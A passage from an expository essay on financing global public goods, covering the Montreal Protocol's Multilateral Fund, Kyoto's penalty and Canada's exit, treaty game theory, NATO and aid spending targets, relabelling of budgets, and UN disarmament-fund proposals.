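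In the five-country game, the other four countries together gain $16 billion when one spends, so they could cover its $6 billion loss and still be $10 billion better off. But each would prefer that the other three pay, so the Fund asks rich members for contributions based on the scale the UN uses for its own budget.

Rich countries can't control the Fund alone. According to the Ozone Secretariat's page on the Executive Committee, the board has seven developed and seven developing countries, and its decisions need a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in each group. If all 14 vote, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. Either group can therefore block a proposal, such as a project that donors consider wasteful or conditions that recipients consider unfair.

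The Fund's budgets for 1991–2026 add up to $6.2 billion, including some money carried over from one three-year period to the next. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new. The previous budget was $965 million.

The Montreal Protocol's technical panel had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, allAfrica reported during the talks, so the agreed $695 million covers 41 to 57 percent of it. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) says many delegates thought the sum too low. Donors had complained in July that the panel based its estimate on the largest cuts the rules might require instead of countries' actual use, and that earlier overestimates had left a lot of money unspent. The panel conceded that it was optimistic to assume that all 19 developing countries outside the Kigali Amendment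 would ratify it.

The *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, treats unspent money as a missed opportunity to cut emissions faster. It also reports that developing countries are ahead of their HCFC schedule, which helps the donors' case because countries are meeting their limits without using all the money. That record is a weaker guide to the next few years, when developing countries must finish eliminating HCFCs while also cutting HFCs.

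### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level over 2008–2012. Canada accepted a 6 percent cut and the United States 7 percent, while developing countries had no limits. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any such treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

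| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Rich members pay for their own changes and, through the Fund, for poorer members' extra costs | Each country with a target pays for its own cuts or buys credits |
| What counts as success | Production and consumption within yearly limits | Emissions within a five-year limit |
| Who verifies | National reports, with air measurements as a check | National reports that international experts review |
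| What a member loses on failure | Possibly its trade in the chemical | Part of its next emissions allowance, and the right to sell permits |
| Whether it can leave | Yes, but it then faces the bans on outsiders | Yes, with a year's notice and no further penalty |

A country that exceeded its Kyoto limit had to give up 1.3 tonnes of its allowance in the next period for every excess tonne. Over five years, the extra 30 percent equals about 5.4 percent interest a year. The penalty was therefore much like a loan of emission rights, and a government that expected to lose office could leave the repayment to its successor.

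Canada emitted roughly 700 million tonnes a year, against an allowance of about 558 million. If it had stayed in the Kyoto Protocol, it would have finished about 710 million tonnes over its five-year limit and had to make up 923 million tonnes in the next period. Peter Kent, the environment minister, said buying enough credits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. The government gave notice in December 2011, and Canada left a year later, two weeks before the first period ended.

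The penalty could not bind Canada because Canada itself had to carry it out. Even a country that stayed in the treaty could avoid the penalty by refusing a target for the next period, which left no allowance to reduce. Japan and Russia refused targets, though for other reasons. A country could also bargain for a looser target. If it owed 900 million tonnes, it could insist on an allowance 900 million tonnes larger. Raising the penalty rate from 1.3 tonnes to 3 would only have given Canada a stronger reason to leave. The treaty also required an amendment to make penalties legally binding, and members never adopted one. A deposit would avoid the main weakness because somebody else would already hold the money when the country broke its promise.

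All 36 countries that took part fully in Kyoto's first period met their targets, nine of them with purchased credits. This record overstates the protocol's success because the countries most likely to miss their targets had stayed out or left. Much of the reduction also came from the collapse of heavy industry in former communist countries in the 1990s, before the protocol existed.

Kyoto sent money to poorer countries by letting rich ones buy credits for emission cuts made there. Some of the credits came from refrigerant factories that destroyed their HFC-23. Michael Wara, a legal scholar, estimated in 2007 that buyers would pay €4.7 billion for cuts that cost less than €100 million. Some factories could earn more from the credits than from the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to keep making refrigerant. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund avoids most of this waste by paying agreed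 costs instead of a market price.

### Why large treaties tend to be shallow

The economist Scott Barrett set out the standard theory of self-enforcing environmental treaties in 1994. It assumes that countries join only if they gain from it, and that members choose what is best for the group. Harstad applies it to the model from the first section. There are five countries, each unit is worth 1 to every country, and providing *x* units costs a country *x*²/2. A country on its own provides 1 unit. In a treaty with *m* members, each provides *m* units, because the members count the benefit to one another.

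| Members | Total protection | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 9 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | – |

The five countries do best as a group when all of them are in the treaty, but a country that leaves gets 16.5 instead of 12.5. With four members, a country that leaves gets 10.5 instead of 9. With three, a member gets 6.5 whether it stays or leaves, so it no longer gains by leaving.

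The limit of three holds for any number of countries in this model. When one of *m* members leaves, it cuts its own contribution by *m* − 1 units, and each of the other *m* − 1 members cuts by 1 unit. The leaver therefore loses 2(*m* − 1) in protection and saves (*m*² − 1)/2 in costs. The saving exceeds the loss whenever *m* is greater than 3. Different cost curves give different limits, and Harstad acknowledges that many real treaties are much larger. Barrett shows more broadly that a treaty can attract many members when it achieves little more than they would have achieved alone.

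A less demanding treaty is also easier to enforce. Suppose that governments in Harstad's repeated version of the game value next year's benefits half as much as this year's. If all five countries promise the full 5 units, they comply only if others are certain to detect cheating. If they promise 3 units, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough.

Now suppose a trade ban lowers an outsider's payoff by slightly more than 1 for each member and doesn't affect the members' payoffs. A country would then get a little under 12.5 by leaving the full treaty, so it would stay. Outsiders would also want to join a treaty with two or three members. The ban has more effect as membership grows, so it is important to start with enough countries. Montreal's negotiators required at least 11 ratifications, from countries with two-thirds of world consumption, before the treaty took effect.

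Kyoto fits the version of the theory without the trade ban. It required costly cuts, imposed nothing on countries that stayed out, and lost two large emitters. Montreal's universal membership fits the version with the ban, but it also fits Barrett's case of a treaty that requires little beyond what countries wanted to do anyway.

### Why a government might want a weak treaty

Free riding explains why strong treaties are hard to get, but not why governments spend years negotiating weak ones. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, trace this to elections. Their argument starts from five premises:

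1. A country's pollution harms a foreign country. Reducing it costs every citizen something, so without a treaty nobody at home would do it.
2. The country has two parties. The green party finds the reduction less costly than the median voter does, and the brown party finds it more costly.
3. The governing party negotiates a treaty that includes a sanction, which the foreign country will certainly impose if the home country doesn't comply.
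4. An election follows, in which the median voter picks the party that will handle the treaty better, although other issues also affect the result.
5. The winner either complies or accepts the sanction.

Suppose that complying costs 4 in the green party's view, 6 in the median voter's and 8 in the brown party's. With a sanction of 10, both parties would comply, so the treaty gives the voter no reason to prefer either. With a sanction of 7, only the green party would comply, and the voter favours it because a cost of 6 is better than a sanction of 7. With a sanction of 5, still only the green party would comply, but the voter would rather bear the sanction and so favours the brown party.

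A green government can therefore help its re-election with a sanction of 7, and a brown one with a sanction of 5. Both treaties are weak, since the country will break them if the brown party wins. Battaglini and Harstad find that governments always choose a weak treaty if they care enough about re-election, even though any treaty worth signing should be strong. Governments also promise larger cuts than they otherwise would, to make up for the chance that the cuts are never made.

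Canada's history matches part of this account. A Liberal government ratified an ambitious target in 2002, and the Conservatives, who took office in 2006, abandoned it. But the green party in the model complies, whereas Canada's emissions had kept rising under the Liberals. Many governments, not Canada alone, also settled Kyoto's penalty, about four years after they had agreed on the targets. Ordinary free riding could explain Canada's exit just as well, particularly since its largest trading partner had stayed out. Battaglini and Harstad tested their theory on four decades of environmental treaties and describe the supporting evidence as preliminary.

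Montreal seems harder to reconcile with the model, because governments facing elections signed a treaty with real sanctions. The US Senate approved it 83–0 under Ronald Reagan, who was not an environmentalist. The two are consistent if compliance was cheap. If the three costs in the example were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, no sanction could make the voter see a difference of more than 0.2 between the parties, so a weak treaty would win few votes.

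### Whether ozone was simply an easy problem

Neither theory therefore rules out the objection that Montreal succeeded because the ozone problem was easy to solve. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Large producers could expect to profit from selling substitutes once a treaty removed cheaper CFCs from the market. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country acted. The United States had no reason to free ride when it could expect about $65 in benefits for every dollar spent. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries' early cuts went beyond what the treaty required and looked largely voluntary.

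The objection is strong for the rich countries that started the treaty, but it doesn't explain why the rest joined. China and India expected to sell hundreds of millions of refrigerators, and their populations face a lower risk of skin cancer than pale-skinned ones. Neither joined in 1987, and both asked for financial help. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had agreed to create the Fund. The timing suggests the money mattered, though the trade bans were also beginning to apply.

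Some substitutes for CFCs were still expensive or unavailable in 1987. Electronics companies, for example, found other ways to clean circuit boards after the Montreal Protocol made it clear that CFCs would disappear. The treaty therefore helped lower the cost of replacing them. Under Kyoto, by contrast, companies couldn't be sure that the limits would outlast the next election.

The Kigali Amendment shows that the same combination of limits, money and trade rules can work for HFCs, which are greenhouse gases. But HFCs also come from a limited number of factories and have substitutes. Carbon dioxide comes from almost every power plant, vehicle and farm, so a ban on trade in everything made with it would hurt the countries that imposed it. The method should work best for other dangers that depend on a few specialised products, which treaty members can count at the border and refuse to sell.

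### Paying for global benefits without a treaty

The World Bank has begun to offer countries money without imposing binding limits on them. It launched its Framework for Financial Incentives in 2025, mainly for middle-income countries whose projects also benefit others, for instance by reducing emissions or the risk of pandemics. The framework offers larger loans, longer repayment periods and grants (Schwab, *Making Global Benefits Pay*, 2026). Shareholder governments have provided enough backing for $2 billion a year in extra lending. The grants come from the Livable Planet Fund, which started with $200 million.

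The Bank tries to give a grant only when a loan would not be enough. Suppose a project costs $100 million and brings the country $90 million in benefits and its neighbours $60 million. A grant of $10 million makes the project worthwhile for the country. A grant equal to the neighbours' full benefit would cost six times as much and achieve the same thing. Applicants must therefore show that they would not have carried out the project anyway. But the country knows its own benefits better than the Bank does, and can get a larger grant by claiming benefits of only $50 million.

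Oxford Economics estimates cited by Schwab show how hard this judgment is. They put the value of a hectare of protected tropical forest at about $5,000 and the lost farming income at about $200, and attribute 70 percent of the value of biodiversity to benefits abroad. If the same share applies to each hectare, the country gains about $1,500 for giving up $200, so by the Bank's test it should need no grant. Yet governments still let farmers clear such forests. The benefits at home may arrive late or go to people other than the farmers. In that case, a long-term loan or a way to pay farmers may be more useful to the country than a larger grant.

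The Multilateral Fund has an easier task because its recipients have already accepted a limit, and the Fund only has to work out what meeting it costs. Recipients that miss the limit also risk losing trade. A World Bank borrower that abandons a project must still repay the loan, but the Framework adds no treaty duty to finish the work.

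## Spending targets for NATO, development aid and African health budgets

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund asks each rich member for a calculated contribution. Governments have more often made a looser commitment, with each promising to aim for a spending target in its own budget. NATO members have done this for defence, rich countries for foreign aid and African governments for health. For climate projects in poorer countries, rich governments instead promised a joint sum.

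| Target | What governments promised | Who has met it |
|---|---|---|
| NATO, 2014 | To move toward 2% of GDP for defence within a decade | 3 of 27 allies in 2014, 28 of 31 in 2025 |
| NATO, 2025 | 5% of GDP by 2035: at least 3.5% for core defence, up to 1.5% for related spending | In 2026, NATO expects 5 allies to reach 3.5% and 17 to reach 1.5% |
| Foreign aid, 1970 | Best efforts to give 0.7% of national income by the mid-1970s | 4 donors in 2024 |
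| African health, 2001 | At least 15% of the annual budget | 3 countries consistently, as of 2025 |
| Climate finance, 2009 | $100 billion a year by 2020, from rich countries together | Two years late, with $115.9 billion in 2022 |
| Climate finance, 2024 | At least $300 billion a year by 2035 | Not yet due |

No court or treaty body can fine a government for missing any of these targets. Their legal force is about equally weak, so it can't explain why most NATO members reached 2 percent while most aid donors never came near 0.7 percent.

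### From 2 percent to 5

NATO's defence ministers first agreed in 2006 to aim to spend 2 percent of GDP on defence. Only four allies met that target in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Wales Summit*. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the allies' leaders endorsed the target in NATO's *Wales Summit Declaration* (2014). Allies below 2 percent promised to halt any decline in defence spending and to "aim to move towards the 2% guideline within a decade". An ally that rose from 1.0 to 1.1 percent by 2024 would have kept that promise. The United States and NATO's Secretary General had reportedly wanted a faster, binding commitment. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) notes that the pledge had no legal force, although many saw it as a historic step.

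Seven allies met NATO's target of spending 2 percent of GDP on defence in 2022, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *NATO's Underspending Problem* counts 23 that met it a decade after the pledge. In March 2026, NATO announced that all allies except Iceland, which has no armed forces, had reported at least 2 percent for 2025. Those figures came from spending plans. By July, NATO had replaced them with actual spending, which was 1.86 percent in Czechia, 1.57 in Slovenia and 1.48 in Albania, according to *Defence Spending* (2026) from ICDS, an Estonian research centre.

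Slovenia is the only NATO member likely to spend less than 2 percent of GDP on defence in 2026, at 1.61 percent, or just under €1.2 billion. It would need roughly €290 million more to reach 2 percent. A note in NATO's tables says the new government inherited this figure when it took office in June and intends to meet the newer, higher target, according to Primorske novice's *Slovenija letos po ocenah Nata edina članica z obrambnimi izdatki pod dvema* (2026).

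The wording became firmer in 2025. In NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025), allies "commit to invest 5% of GDP annually" by 2035 and agree to submit yearly plans showing a credible path to the 3.5 percent for core defence. They will review the path in 2029. Spain obtained an exemption around the time of the summit. ICDS expects the European allies and Canada together to spend $634 billion, or 2.53 percent of GDP, in 2026. Reaching 3.5 percent would take about $240 billion more a year at the present size of their economies.

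### Russia, the target or American pressure

Between 2014 and 2022, defence spending by the European allies and Canada grew by 33 percent after inflation, or 3.6 percent a year. From 2022 to 2025 it grew by 54 percent, or about 15 percent a year. The 2 percent target was the same in both periods, but Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. About two thirds of the total increase since 2014 came after 2022.

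NATO's spending target also can't explain why allies bordering Russia or Ukraine spent more on their militaries than similar allies, since all of them had accepted the same target. *Contributing to the global public good* (Krüger and Neugart, 2026) compared each ally that shares a land border with Russia or Ukraine to a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of allies without such a border whose economies and military spending had followed a similar path before 2014. By 2022 the border countries were spending on average about one percentage point of GDP more than their twins, according to TU Darmstadt's *Turning point by increasing defense expenditures?*.

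The method can't show what the target added across the whole alliance, because the twins had signed up to it too. Krüger and Neugart came a little closer by comparing the safer allies with wealthy countries outside NATO. They found that the safer allies had not cut their military spending. A pure free rider would have cut it, since Poland and the Baltic states were now paying for more of the shared protection. The promise to halt any decline may have kept these governments from making cuts, or they may have been worried about Crimea too.

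The clustering of budgets just above 2 percent is better evidence that the target affected spending. Of the 28 allies above 2 percent in 2025, ICDS describes 12 as having only just cleared it. If fear of Russia alone set budgets, they should be spread more widely, since allies differ in wealth and in distance from the front. This clustering suggests that finance ministries treated 2 percent as the minimum for a respectable ally and stopped there. On this reading, the invasion made governments willing to spend, and the reluctant ones used the target to decide how much was enough.

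Even that took a long time. *NATO at 70* (Kim and Sandler, 2020) found that smaller, poorer allies were still free riding on the large, rich ones in 2011–2017, which includes the first three years after the pledge. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia, which are small and border Russia, now spend the highest shares of GDP in the alliance on core defence.

The effect of American pressure is less clear. In *Transatlantic Shakedown*, Becker, Kreps and colleagues (2024) compared US presidents' public statements with allies' spending and concluded that harsh language was "at best ineffective" and might do damage in the long run. Yet NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte says the allies would never have agreed on 5 percent without pressure from Donald Trump, according to Agence Europe's *Allies commit to spending 5% of their GDP on defence by 2035*. Rutte has good reason to credit Trump, because the alliance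 needs him. But his claim doesn't really conflict with the study's findings, because agreeing to a target is different from spending the money.

A threat to leave is also stronger than criticism, which only embarrasses an ally, because an American withdrawal would remove the protection on which the ally free rides. In June 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and said America's "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether others met their targets. If he meant the US share of NATO's common funds, that is about $775 million a year, roughly 0.1 percent of what the other allies spend on defence, so the possible loss of American troops is a far bigger threat.

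### Promises that voters can read

Many of these targets rely on publicity instead of penalties. Governments pledge what they will do, an international body publishes the pledges, and voters are supposed to punish governments that fall short. Under the Paris climate agreement, each country writes its own target, an approach called pledge-and-review. In *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision*, Melnick (2025) asks whether this works when leaders know that voters will read their pledges.

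Suppose effort *a* on a global public good brings a country a benefit of *a* and costs it *ωa*²/2. For the typical voter *ω* is 1, so the ideal effort is 1. An "honest" leader has the same ideal. A "captured" leader also protects an industry that would lose money, so *ω* is effectively 2 and the ideal effort is 0.5. The voter doesn't know which kind of leader is in office and can't observe effort directly, only a result that depends on both effort and luck.

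Without any pledges, both kinds of leader do more than they would like, because a good result makes them look honest. If holding office is worth 1 and luck has a standard deviation of 1, the equations give an effort of 1.38 for the honest leader and 0.69 for the captured one. The voter re-elects anyone whose result exceeds 1.03, halfway between the two efforts, so an honest leader wins 63 percent of the time and a captured one 37 percent.

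Effort is still 1.38 and 0.69 if leaders first announce a pledge, which the international body publishes. If honest leaders made bold pledges more often than captured ones, voters would be more lenient toward anyone who had made one, so captured leaders would start making them too. The copying ends only when both kinds are equally likely to pledge boldly, at which point voters learn nothing from the pledge. A more competent international body would not help, because captured leaders could still make bold pledges as easily as honest ones.

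Honest pledges could be worse. In a companion model, *Global Public Goods Provision, Information Dissemination, and Domestic Politics* (2025), Melnick assumes that the international body gets truthful reports. Voters then learn from these what kind of leader they have and stop judging by results, so leaders no longer gain votes by trying harder. In the example, they would fall back to 1 and 0.5.

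In both models, voters influence effort through what they see of performance. If luck in the first example had a standard deviation of 2, the honest leader's effort would drop from 1.38 to 1.20, because voters would learn less about the leader from a good result. Better statistics can therefore raise effort, which bolder promises can't, but only up to a point. Melnick finds that effort declines again when voters see performance almost perfectly. NATO publishes defence budgets every year under a common definition, and this may matter more than the pledges leaders sign at summits.

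The models leave out much that matters for NATO, including the enemy and the allies' ability to retaliate. They also treat a pledge purely as a message, but a defence minister who can cite a spending target signed by the prime minister may get more money in budget talks even if no voter has heard of the target. Melnick's pledges carry no sanction, unlike the treaties that Battaglini and Harstad studied, so the result is not evidence against promises backed by a deposit or a fine.

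### Fifty years of 0.7 percent

The UN General Assembly adopted the aid target in 1970. Under it, each economically advanced country would "exert its best efforts" to give 0.7 percent of its national product in aid by the middle of the decade. Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind members, and the United States never accepted the target.

Donors gave $212 billion in aid in 2024, or 0.33 percent of their combined income, according to the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the official aid statistics. That is roughly the same share as in 1970. If they had met the 0.7 percent target, they would have given $450 billion. Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark exceeded the target. The United States gave the most in dollars, $63 billion, but this was only 0.22 percent of its income. In mid-2025 the OECD forecast that total aid would fall by another 9 to 17 percent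 that year.

The 0.7 percent aid target has a weak foundation. A commission led by Lester Pearson, a former prime minister of Canada, recommended it in 1969 as the public part of a wider goal of 1 percent for all money flowing to poor countries. In 2005 Michael Clemens and Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development applied the kind of growth model behind the target to newer data and got an aid goal for the poorest countries of about 0.01 percent of rich countries' income. In their view, the 0.7 percent target survived as a lobbying tool and has little to do with what anybody needs. Its weak foundation may not matter much for its effect, since 2 percent for defence is also a round number, but it gives finance ministers an easy excuse for missing the target.

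Britain tried to make the target harder to abandon by writing it into law in 2015, two years after first reaching 0.7 percent. The law only requires a minister who misses the target to explain why to Parliament, and the government cut aid to 0.5 percent in 2021 with the law still in force. In February 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3 percent by 2027 to pay for more defence, the reverse of the proposals to turn arms budgets to peaceful uses. Unlike the defence target, the aid target had no frightened neighbour or powerful ally insisting that Britain meet it.

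The steadiest donors are mostly small countries, although free-riding theory predicts that small countries will give least. Their voters have long been willing to fund aid for its own sake, so their governments might have given about as much without a target.

### A joint sum with no shares

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, rich countries pledged to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, from public or private sources, for climate action in developing countries. The conference only "took note" of the accord containing this pledge, and the UN climate talks formally adopted the goal a year later. The OECD counted $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022. Private investment that governments helped bring in rose by half in 2022, to $21.9 billion.

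Nobody decided how much each country owed. If the total falls $17 billion short, as it did in 2020, every government can say that other countries owed the missing money. The five countries in the earlier game would have the same problem if they promised a joint $50 billion without agreeing to pay $10 billion each.

The new goal, agreed in Baku in 2024, repeats the omission. Rich countries are to "take the lead" in providing at least $300 billion a year by 2035, and the agreement calls more broadly on everyone to reach $1.3 trillion. Inflation will also make the target easier to meet. At 2.5 percent a year, $300 billion in 2035 would buy what about $230 billion bought in 2024.

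### Fifteen percent for health

African heads of state met in Abuja, Nigeria, in April 2001 to discuss AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. They pledged to set a target of at least 15 percent of their annual budgets for health, and in the same declaration urged donors to meet the target of 0.7 percent of GNP for development aid. Ten years later, WHO found that only Tanzania had reached 15 percent. Twenty-six countries had raised the share going to health and 11 had lowered it. In 2025 the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, named Rwanda, Botswana and Cabo Verde as the only countries that consistently met the target, and said about 30 others were well below 10 percent.

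Whether a country meets the target can depend on whether aid that passes through its budget counts, which the declaration doesn't make clear. For example, a government might spend $100 million of its own $1 billion budget on health, or 10 percent. If donors then give it $50 million for clinics and it moves $20 million of its own health money to roads, health's share rises to 12.4 percent with the aid included ($130 million out of $1.05 billion) but falls to 8 percent without it. WHO's main measure now leaves the aid out, and by that measure Rwanda looks much less impressive than it does in older tables.

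### Does health aid replace governments' own money?

The $20 million that went to roads is an example of fungibility. In the extreme case, a finance ministry treats the donor's whole $50 million as general income. If it would normally spend a tenth of any extra income on health, it lets health spending rise by $5 million, to $105 million, and uses the other $45 million elsewhere. The donor's accounts still accurately show $50 million worth of clinics.

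However, a government can withdraw only money it would otherwise have spent. If it had been putting only $20 million of its own into health, the $50 million in aid would have raised the total by at least $30 million. Aid is therefore hardest to divert when it pays for something the recipient hardly funds, or when it is large compared with what the recipient spends.

The best-known estimate of displacement comes from a 2010 study in *The Lancet* by Chunling Lu and colleagues, who used regressions on data from developing countries for 1995–2006 to estimate how governments' own health spending changed with health aid. Each extra dollar of health aid to a government was associated with a fall of 43 cents to $1.14 in its own health spending, depending on the data and the model. Aid to charities and other bodies outside government was associated with a rise in government health spending. With displacement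 of 43 cents per dollar, the $50 million in the example would add $28.5 million to health spending, while at $1.14 the country would spend $7 million less on health than it would have without the aid.

Critics of the estimate argued that causation could run the other way, because donors may step in when a government in crisis cuts its health budget. Lu and colleagues tried to address this by using earlier values of the variables to predict later ones, but David Roodman, who reran their numbers, doubted that this had separated cause from effect. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid also reanalysed the data and found in 2012 that the displacement was no longer statistically significant once they excluded doubtful and outlying observations.

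The way the data were calculated can also make aid appear to displace government spending when it hasn't. Lu and colleagues calculated a government's own spending by subtracting the aid that donors reported giving it from its total health spending. Suppose a ministry spends $100 million of its own money, and a donor reports $20 million in aid but pays it straight to foreign consultants. The $20 million never enters the ministry's accounts, but subtracting it gives $80 million, so each dollar of aid seems to have displaced a dollar of the ministry's own spending. Nicolas Van de Sijpe separated aid that probably passes through budgets from aid that probably doesn't, and concluded in 2013 that health and education aid were only partly fungible.

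Some displacement seems likely, but nobody has a reliable figure for it, and it isn't always bad. A health minister who expects the donor to leave in three years would be unwise to hire nurses on permanent contracts, and health money moved to building a road to a clinic may also save lives. The end of aid is a greater worry, because Joseph Dieleman and Michael Hanlon found in 2014 that governments on average cut their own health spending when aid rose but did not restore it when aid fell. If that pattern holds, the aid cuts of 2025 will reduce total health spending by more than the original aid raised it.

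Donors can make it harder for aid to displace a government's own spending by attaching conditions to the recipient's budget. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, holds back at least 15 percent of a country's allocation unless the government commits more of its own money. This only works if the Fund can tell what the government would have spent otherwise, which the regressions also failed to estimate.

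### Meeting a target by relabelling

Governments can also reach a target by counting differently. Britain met NATO's 2 percent target in 2015, but the House of Commons Defence Committee found that it would have fallen short if it had not started counting items such as war pensions. NATO's rules allowed this. According to NATO (2026), core defence spending includes pensions for retired soldiers and civilian staff. It also includes a share of spending on police and coast guards, in proportion to the number who could realistically deploy abroad as soldiers.

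Allies also promised in 2014 to spend at least 20 percent of their defence budgets on major equipment and related research, which is a partial safeguard because pensions don't count toward that target. CSIS calculates that the average share for equipment rose from 13 percent in 2014 to almost 32 percent in 2025, so a large part of the new money did buy weapons. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, reports that a country's defence spending as a share of GDP predicts its material military power well. Allies mostly keep their measures of readiness secret, so outsiders have to rely on budgets.

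The 1.5 percent target added in 2025 leaves far more room for relabelling. It covers protecting infrastructure, defending networks, preparing civilians, encouraging innovation and strengthening the arms industry, all of which governments were already doing. NATO's definition of core defence leaves out civil defence, but "civil preparedness" counts toward the new category. In 2025 Italian ministers suggested counting a €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily. For the European allies and Canada, 1.5 percent of 2026 GDP is about $375 billion a year.

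NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) reports that 17 allies are on course to meet the 1.5 percent target in the second year of a ten-year plan, compared with five for the 3.5 percent target. NATO doesn't explain the difference. Some allies may already have been spending that much on infrastructure and resilience, in which case the target has so far changed little except their accounting. ICDS notes that NATO's official figures omit progress on the 1.5 percent target, so outsiders can do little to check it.

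Donor countries may count the cost of housing refugees within their own borders as aid for the refugees' first year. This came to about $28 billion in 2024, or 13 percent of all aid. Germany first reached the 0.7 percent target in 2016, after more than a million asylum seekers had arrived. About a quarter of its aid that year was spent on refugees inside Germany, and without that spending the figure would have been a little over 0.5 percent. The spending was real and humane, but Germany would have had to pay for it with or without an aid target, and the money stayed in the country.

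Climate finance has the loosest definitions of all, because each donor largely decides for itself what counts. Reuters reported in 2023 that Italy had counted an investment in chocolate and ice cream shops across Asia, and that Japan had counted a new coal-fired power station in Bangladesh. Loans also count at face value, so a donor that lends $100 million at slightly below the market rate may give up only $10 million in interest but still count the full $100 million toward the goal. Loans made up about two thirds of the public money in 2022. The charity Oxfam estimated the real value of that year's $116 billion at $28 billion to $35 billion, after counting only the part of each loan that amounted to a gift and discounting projects with little connection to climate.

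The Copenhagen accord called for "new and additional" money but never defined the phrase, so most donors count the same spending toward both their aid and their climate targets. In 2023 Britain widened what it counted as climate finance to include part of its payments to development banks. Britain's aid watchdog calculated that the change brought the country £1.7 billion closer to its £11.6 billion climate promise without any new spending.

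## Disarmament funds and the Nunn–Lugar programme

Britain paid for part of its recent defence increase by cutting aid. Since the 1950s, governments and scientists have proposed moving money the other way, with countries cutting their military budgets together and putting some of the savings into a common fund. No such fund has opened. According to SIPRI (2026), world military spending grew for the eleventh year running in 2025 and reached $2,887 billion, or 2.5 percent of the world's output. From 1992, however, the United States spent part of its defence budget on reducing a danger it shared with other countries, by paying to dismantle weapons of its former enemy, the Soviet Union.

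### Ten percent of ten percent

Under Article 26 of the UN Charter, the Security Council is supposed to plan for the regulation of weapons so that they use as little of the world's wealth as possible. Its early disarmament talks had deadlocked by 1950, and governments began to suggest their own formulas. The table combines two recent formulas with formulas from *Establishment of an international disarmament fund for development* (1984), a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

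| Proposal | Cut in military budgets | Payment to the common fund | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1955 | Gradual, with no fixed size | A quarter of the savings | No fund |
| Soviet Union, 1958 | 10–15% by four major powers | Part of the savings | The UN General Assembly rejected it, 39–10 |
| Brazil, 1964 | Whatever countries agreed | 20% of the savings | No fund |
| Soviet Union, 1973 | 10%, once, by the Security Council's five permanent members | 10% of the savings | The Assembly adopted it, 83–2, but nobody paid |
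| France, 1978 | None at first | $1 billion at the start, then payments according to weapons held | UN studies and a conference |
| Nobel laureates, 2021 | 2% a year by every country | Half of the savings | World spending kept rising |
| Fossil Fuel Treaty fund, 2026 | None required | An "agreed percentage" of military budgets | No treaty yet |

The Soviet plan of 1973 got furthest. It called on the five permanent members of the Security Council to cut their military budgets by a tenth and give a tenth of the savings to developing countries. That share is 1 percent of the military budget, the same as in Sinn's 1% Treaty, though the Soviet Union seems to have meant the cut to happen only once. At 2025 spending levels, the five would pay $16.4 billion in total. UNODA (2019), the UN's disarmament office, records that 38 countries abstained when the General Assembly voted on the plan, including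 China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. These four then refused to join the committee that was to distribute the money, and the committee never formally met.

Four of the five countries that would have had to pay therefore never agreed to it, and an Assembly vote could not force them to. The payers would also have held only five of the committee's 18 seats, whereas donors to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund can block any project.

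The United States objected that countries had no common definition of military spending and no way to verify a cut. Later events supported this objection. In 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev disclosed a defence budget of 77 billion roubles, almost four times the figure his government had been publishing. A 10 percent cut in the published figure could have left real spending unchanged.

Mexico tried to solve this problem with a companion resolution in 1973, which led to a standard UN form for reporting military budgets. During the 1980s, only about two dozen Western countries filled it in, and the Soviet Union and its allies refused. Verification is still hard. SIPRI estimates that Russia classified about 79 percent of its national defence budget in 2025.

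UNIDIR compared three ways to finance a fund and found a weakness in each. Countries could contribute what they saved through disarmament, but the treaties of the time had saved little, and nobody could say what governments would have spent without them. A levy on armaments would raise money immediately, but its income would rise as countries armed, a flaw it shares with Sinn's bonds, and some feared that it would make the arms race look legitimate. A levy on particular weapons would also cause disputes over which ones to count, since a tax on tanks would fall on land powers and a tax on warships on naval powers. Voluntary contributions would avoid these disputes but leave the fund's income uncertain.

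France continued to promote the idea, and in 1987 the UN held a conference on disarmament and development in New York, which the United States did not attend. A spokeswoman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) called disarmament and development "two distinct issues". Rosenblum (1987), in *The U.N. Disarmament and Development Conference*, adds that Washington rejected any automatic claim by poor countries on money from Western defence cuts. The Heritage Foundation, in *The Hidden Agenda for the U.N. Conference on Disarmament and Development*, dismissed the "disarmament dividend" as a Soviet line meant to win support for Soviet arms proposals. The delegates agreed on a programme of action, but not on a fund or any other way to carry it out.

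Military budgets fell sharply when the cold war ended, without any of these schemes, and governments kept the savings. According to UNODA, the General Assembly has not pursued a separate agreement on cutting military budgets since 1989.

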